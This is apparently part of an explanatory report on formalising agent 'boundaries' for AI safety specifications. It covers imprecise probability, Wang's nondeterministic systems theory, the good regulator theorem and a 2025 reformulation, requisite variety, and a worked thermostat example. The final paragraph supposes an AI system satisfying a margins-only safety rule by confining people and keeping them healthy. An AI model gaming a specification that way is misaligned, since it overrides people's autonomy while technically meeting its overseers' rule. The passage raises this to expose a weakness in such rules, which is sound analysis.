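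Probabilities contain more information but require more knowledge. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, davidad and Lynch (2023) gave the example of a chess opponent, whose brain it makes no sense to model with exact probabilities. They favoured imprecise probability, which allows ranges of odds and includes both kinds of rule as special cases.

A set of possible futures is useful in a safety proof because a guarantee covers all of them, including whatever a clever adversary might choose. But a one-in-a-billion accident also counts as fully possible, so a rule against every possible injury would probably forbid driving an ambulance.

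Sets also don't work with Critch's measures as they stand, because mutual information requires probabilities. In the earlier example of an unreliable copy of a coin toss, the inside can become 0 or 1 whichever way the coin lands, so the set of possible outcomes doesn't show the leak.

In February 2025, Paul Wang's *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* took up an open problem in Myers's theory, which already had examples of nondeterministic systems but handled their trajectories badly. Wang points out that the odds for each moment don't determine the odds for a whole history. Suppose a wall has a 1% chance of being breached on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that it stays intact for 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a single event at the start decides whether it is breached on every day or on none, the chance is 99%. The daily odds are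 the same in both cases, but a requirement that a boundary remain intact applies to the whole history.

Wang therefore lets a system's state at each step include its history so far. He uses Markov categories, a general setting for uncertain processes that covers both sets of possibilities and probability distributions. Each system has its own named source of uncertainty, Ω, and its update rule is S × I × Ω → S, so the state, the input and the value of Ω together determine the next state. Wang's forum post of the same title (2025) explains why he avoided the usual convention of a single source of randomness for everything. If two modellers each use their own universal source, someone has to reconcile the two sources to join the models. For example, two tanks that each have a one-in-ten chance of overflowing will both overflow one time in a hundred if their water supplies are independent, but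 one time in ten if the same storm fills both.

To join two histories, Wang assumes that the inside and the outside are independent given what crosses the interface between them. This is essentially the condition for a Markov blanket. Critch treats that condition as something to measure. Because Wang assumes it, his construction can describe the behaviour of well-separated systems but can't establish that a person or a cell is one.

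The draft also had technical faults. Wang wrote in March 2025 that some of its conditions were too restrictive and did not capture what he wanted. His later revision, *Nondeterministic behaviors in the double operadic theory of systems*, allows a system's updates to be random but requires the connections between interfaces to be deterministic, so a pipe that clogs at random would have to be modeled as a system rather than a connection. The revision also shows how to turn a probabilistic model into a possibilistic one by keeping the outcomes that can occur and dropping their probabilities. This is a simple example of translation between models, which Miyazono wanted for boundaries.

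### Recognising the same violation in another model

Miyazono's test requires someone to recognise a boundary violation from one scientific model in another, and the comparison maps help to show what this would involve. One such map goes from the joined tanks to their total contents. Any condition on the total, such as "more than 150 litres", translates directly into a condition on the two tanks. But "the left tank holds more than 95 litres" has no exact equivalent in the simpler model, because a total of 160 could mean 100 and 60 or 80 and 80. The simpler model can still sometimes show that a violation has not occurred, since a total of 80 means the left tank cannot hold more than 95.

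Likewise, a model that tracks only where people's bodies are in a room cannot represent a cut through the skin. A cautious translation would treat every state that might hide a cut as a violation, which could rule out nearly everything, while a permissive one would miss real cuts. To pass Miyazono's test, the second model must contain enough detail to distinguish the cases that matter, because no theory of translation can restore detail that the modellers left out.

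In many other pairs of models, neither is a simplified version of the other. davidad and Lynch had such cases in mind when they listed decisions that draw on several sciences, such as how to respond to a pandemic or which treatments to suggest to a cancer patient. They hoped for formal translations between definitions of a system, ultimately in terms of what one can observe, and did not expect one definition to cover every system. Such translations require models with a precise meaning, and they doubted that anyone could have much confidence in a model made of more than 100,000 lines of mathematically ill-specified code.

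If the attempt succeeded, a safety specification could state each prohibition once, in the model that best describes the harm. Without translation between models, a plan might pass a check only because the checker used a model in which the harm does not appear. Someone would still have to write the original prohibition, including when a patient's consent makes the surgeon's cut acceptable.

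## Regulation and the states an agent must stay within

The good regulator theorem, the subject of Virgo's talk, comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Six months before the workshop, one of its organisers had listed the theorem among the inspirations for a theory of agents that might help with AI alignment, though he put the word "theorem" in quotation marks (Baltieri, 2023, *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*).

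### What Conant and Ashby proved

Engineers often build a model of a system before trying to control it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that this step is necessary. They thought the result would lay the foundation for a "theoretical neurology", since a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to model its surroundings.

One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The regulator is in the hunter's brain, the system is the bird, the gun and everything else that affects the shot, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Let S be the set of possible states of the system, R the set of possible responses by the regulator, and Z the set of outcomes. A fixed function ψ: R × S → Z gives the outcome of each response in each state. The regulator's policy, P(R | S), gives the probability of each response in each state.

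Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), which measures how unpredictable they are. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h: S → R, so it always gives the same response to the same state.

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator randomises only between responses that lead to the same outcome. If the regulator sometimes chose responses with different outcomes in the same state, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall, so it would not be optimal. The second step removes the remaining randomness, which does not affect the outcome, and leaves one response for each state.

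*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with three equally likely states. The regulator produces outcome z₁ in two of them, but in the third it chooses with equal probability between a response that gives z₁ and one that gives z₃. Outcome z₁ therefore has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that gives z₁, the entropy falls to zero.

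The argument is sound, but its conclusion is much weaker than the title. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". They also use "model" in a very weak sense. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copies the system's state would qualify. So would one that gives the same response in every state, because a constant function is still a mapping. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's exact state, so it has nothing to infer. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would score very well.

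Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a reason to keep a model. The regulator must store a summary of its data before it learns which of many tasks it faces. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. The smallest summary that still allows the best choice is then equivalent to the probability of each state of the system given the data. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, but the result requires optimal decisions and a summary with no unnecessary information, and few organisms can meet either condition exactly.

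### The law of requisite variety

One of Friday's small groups tried to generalise an older result, which *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents as a game played on a table of outcomes. Each row is a disturbance and each column a response. The regulator sees the disturbance, chooses a response, and gets the outcome where the row and column meet. Its goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible, because an organism can survive only a few.

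The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that a single response never gives the same result against two disturbances. With r disturbances and c responses, the regulator then cannot keep the number of different outcomes below r/c. The following table, which is not Ashby's, has six disturbances and three responses.

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
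|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | c | d |
| 2 | c | **a** | e |
| 3 | d | e | **a** |
| 4 | **b** | d | c |
| 5 | e | **b** | f |
| 6 | f | f | **b** |

Each response can produce outcome *a* against only one disturbance, so three responses can produce it against at most three. The other three disturbances must lead to at least one other outcome. The choices in bold achieve the minimum of 6/3 = 2 outcomes.

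Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment, and that no new device could overturn it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. But the minimum depends on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc). A roof, for example, is a single response that keeps out rain, snow and hail. Applying the law therefore requires knowing how many disturbances a single response can deal with.

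Ashby had already extended the law to repeated outcomes and to disturbances that vary randomly over time, so the Berkeley group presumably wanted something further. Miyazono did not describe the generalisation that Biehl wrote up.

The law also helps explain why a good boundary lets some information in. Variety from outside threatens the higher organisms, yet they have sensitive skins and often seek out new stimulation. Ashby's explanation is that an organism must take in some of this variety as information to block the rest. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin detects the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. Critch's definition allows for this, because such a signal does not count as infiltration.

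### Membranes and margins

The cow has a skin and a range of temperatures within which it can live. After the workshop, Miyazono thought these two kinds of boundary were different enough to need different names. He suggested "membrane" for a boundary that separates an agent's body from its environment, whether or not the boundary is made of matter. He suggested "margin" or "viability regime" for a range of conditions, which separates the states in which an agent is happy from those in which it is sad.

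In these terms, the surgeon in davidad's example crosses a patient's membrane to keep the patient within the margins of life, while the tumour threatens those margins from inside the membrane.

The two meanings of "boundary" may well have caused confusion in Berkeley. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, trace the idea of an organism's "viability boundary" to Ashby and note that it is of current interest in artificial life, the field of many of the participants. A viability boundary is the edge of the range of states an organism must stay within, whereas Critch's formulas describe membranes.

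Regulation theory formalises margins because its central question is whether an agent can stay within a given set of good states. The theory assumes the membrane, since someone has to divide the world into a regulator and a system before applying it.

### The theorem of 2025

Virgo, Biehl and Baltieri published their own good regulator theorem in August 2025 with Matteo Capucci, an ARIA-funded independent researcher. They say it arose partly from an effort to remove the technical assumptions from the free energy principle, a theory of living systems closely related to active inference. It is later work by participants, and its acknowledgements do not mention the workshop, but Virgo had probably presented some of the argument in Berkeley. The Topos Institute post lists forward-closed subspaces among the ideas from his talk, and these are central to the new theorem but absent from the old one.

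The theorem describes an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that run in discrete steps. (From here on, S stands for the agent's possible sensor readings, and R for a set of joint states.)

- The agent has a set of states X. A function r: X → A gives its action in each state, and a function u: X × S → X gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading.
- The environment has a set of states Y. A function e: Y × A → Y × S takes its present state and the agent's action, and gives its next state and a sensor reading.

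At each step the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent updates its state. Together they form a closed system with the rule

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

An observer chooses a *good set* G, which contains the acceptable pairs (x, y). G can restrict only the environment, as with a thermostat that regulates a room, or only the agent, as with an animal that regulates its own body temperature.

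The agent is a *good regulator* if there is a nonempty *regulating set* R of such pairs that lies within G and is forward-closed, meaning that h maps every pair in R to a pair in R. If the agent and environment start in R, they stay in R and therefore in G. The definition does not guarantee this for other starting points.

Virgo and colleagues then show that an observer can treat R as a description of what the agent believes. In state x, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

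ψ(x) = {y | (x, y) ∈ R}.

Similarly, φ(x) = {y | (x, y) ∈ G} is the set of environment states that satisfy the agent's goal when the agent is in state x. Both are sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached.

To count as beliefs, the sets ψ(x) must change as evidence requires. Someone who knows that the environment is in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s can deduce that its new state is in

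update(B, a, s) = {y′ | e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

The belief map ψ is consistent if update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every state and reading. An agent can forget, so its new belief may be less precise than the evidence allows, but it must include every possibility that the old belief and the evidence leave open.

An agent is a *subjective good regulator* if its belief map is consistent, its beliefs always imply that its goal is satisfied (ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x)), and its belief is not a contradiction in at least one state (ψ(x) ≠ ∅). The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator with sets G and R exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the maps φ and ψ.

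The proof matches the conditions in pairs. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies within G exactly when every ψ(x) lies within φ(x). For the remaining pair, suppose y is a state the agent believes possible. Then (x, y) is in R. If R is forward-closed, the next pair is also in R, so the environment's next state is among those the agent will then believe possible, which is the consistency condition. The same reasoning works in reverse.

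Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, the theorem doesn't require the regulator to be optimal or simple, or to see the whole state of the environment. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, on a related result in control theory called the internal model principle, still required a controller that could observe everything it controlled. The theorem is more general because it uses "model" in a different sense. The maps are R and G "in disguise", as Virgo and colleagues put it, so the theorem restates a fact about dynamics in terms of belief without adding any fact about the agent's insides.

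### A thermostat and a doorstop

The following example does not come from the paper. A room's temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the good values are 2 and 3. A thermostat has two states, heat, which raises the temperature by one, and cool, which lowers it by one. The temperature stays the same if it would otherwise go below 1 or above 4. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches to heat if it is 2 or less, and to cool otherwise.

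Four pairs have a good temperature, and one step from each gives:

| Present state | Next state | Still good? |
|---|---|---|
| (heat, 2) | (cool, 3) | yes |
| (cool, 3) | (heat, 2) | yes |
| (heat, 3) | (cool, 4) | no |
| (cool, 2) | (heat, 1) | no |

The first two pairs lead to each other, so {(heat, 2), (cool, 3)} is a regulating set. It is the only one, because the other two pairs lead straight out of the good set.

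The belief map is therefore ψ(heat) = {2} and ψ(cool) = {3}, so an observer can say that each state of the thermostat "believes" one temperature. The beliefs also update correctly. A thermostat that believes the temperature is 2 and heats the room should expect a reading of 3. When it gets that reading, it switches to cool, the state that believes 3. If it starts in the pair (heat, 3), its belief is false, and the room overheats for one step and then recovers.

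Virgo and colleagues consider a doorstop. It has only one state, so it always has the same "belief", that the door is somewhere in R and will still be in R at the next step. The theorem applies, but they call this interpretation trivial and say it isn't necessarily a good idea to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who eliminates suspects as clues come in and whose beliefs depend on what has happened. Many simple robots fall between the two.

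Artificial life researchers have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model, and these had looked like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's claim. The new theorem covers them because it counts trivial models. Knowing that a good regulator has a model is therefore of very little use without also knowing how much of that model is trivial. Virgo and colleagues do not try to separate out the trivial part.

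### What this offers a safety specification

The regulating set is probably the most useful idea here for davidad's purposes, and it does not depend on the notion of belief. If a verifier has a model of a person and their surroundings, including the effects of an AI's plan, it can prove that the person always stays within certain margins by finding one regulating set that contains the present state and checking a single step from each of its members. In the thermostat example, two checks give a guarantee for all time. People who verify software use the same kind of proof and call such a set an inductive invariant. The verifier does not need to find the largest regulating set, which may be much harder.

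The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and the theorem covers only deterministic systems. Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to possibilistic systems would be straightforward, but that the extension to probabilities is not obvious. The possibilistic version could be very strict. If a draught might lower the room's temperature by one extra degree at any step, the thermostat would have no regulating set, however rare draughts were, because a draught could take the room from 3 to 1 while the thermostat was cooling.

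More seriously for a workshop on boundaries, the observer has to supply much of what the participants wanted to find. Virgo and colleagues list three choices that an observer must make:

1. which system to treat as the agent, and where to draw its boundary;
2. what to interpret the agent as trying to do;
3. how to interpret it as achieving this, which includes the choice of a regulating set.

They suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible choice at once or by scoring the choices numerically. Critch's measures of leakage could provide such a score for the agent's edge, and regulation theory could then describe whether the agent inside it stays within its margins. Neither approach provides a way to search for the edge.

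The choice of a goal is harder to reconcile with Critch's hope for a definition that does not depend on anyone's values, because somebody has to decide which states belong in the good set. Virgo and colleagues mention that the set could be all the states in which the system still exists. Observers might agree on that set fairly easily, but it would include states of great pain.

The theory does not define a violation by someone else, even once the agent and its goal are settled. It treats everything outside the agent as a single environment, and a burglar who leaves the window open can have the same effect on the room as a cold night. To tell them apart, a definition would have to represent the burglar as a separate agent and compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

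The definition also doesn't require the agent to do any of the regulating itself. A prisoner whose guards control the heating and bring regular meals may stay within the margins of life as reliably as a free person does, and both would then count as good regulators. If a safety rule protected only those margins, an AI system could satisfy it by confining people and keeping them healthy, even though davidad wanted boundaries to formalise respect for autonomy, among other things.
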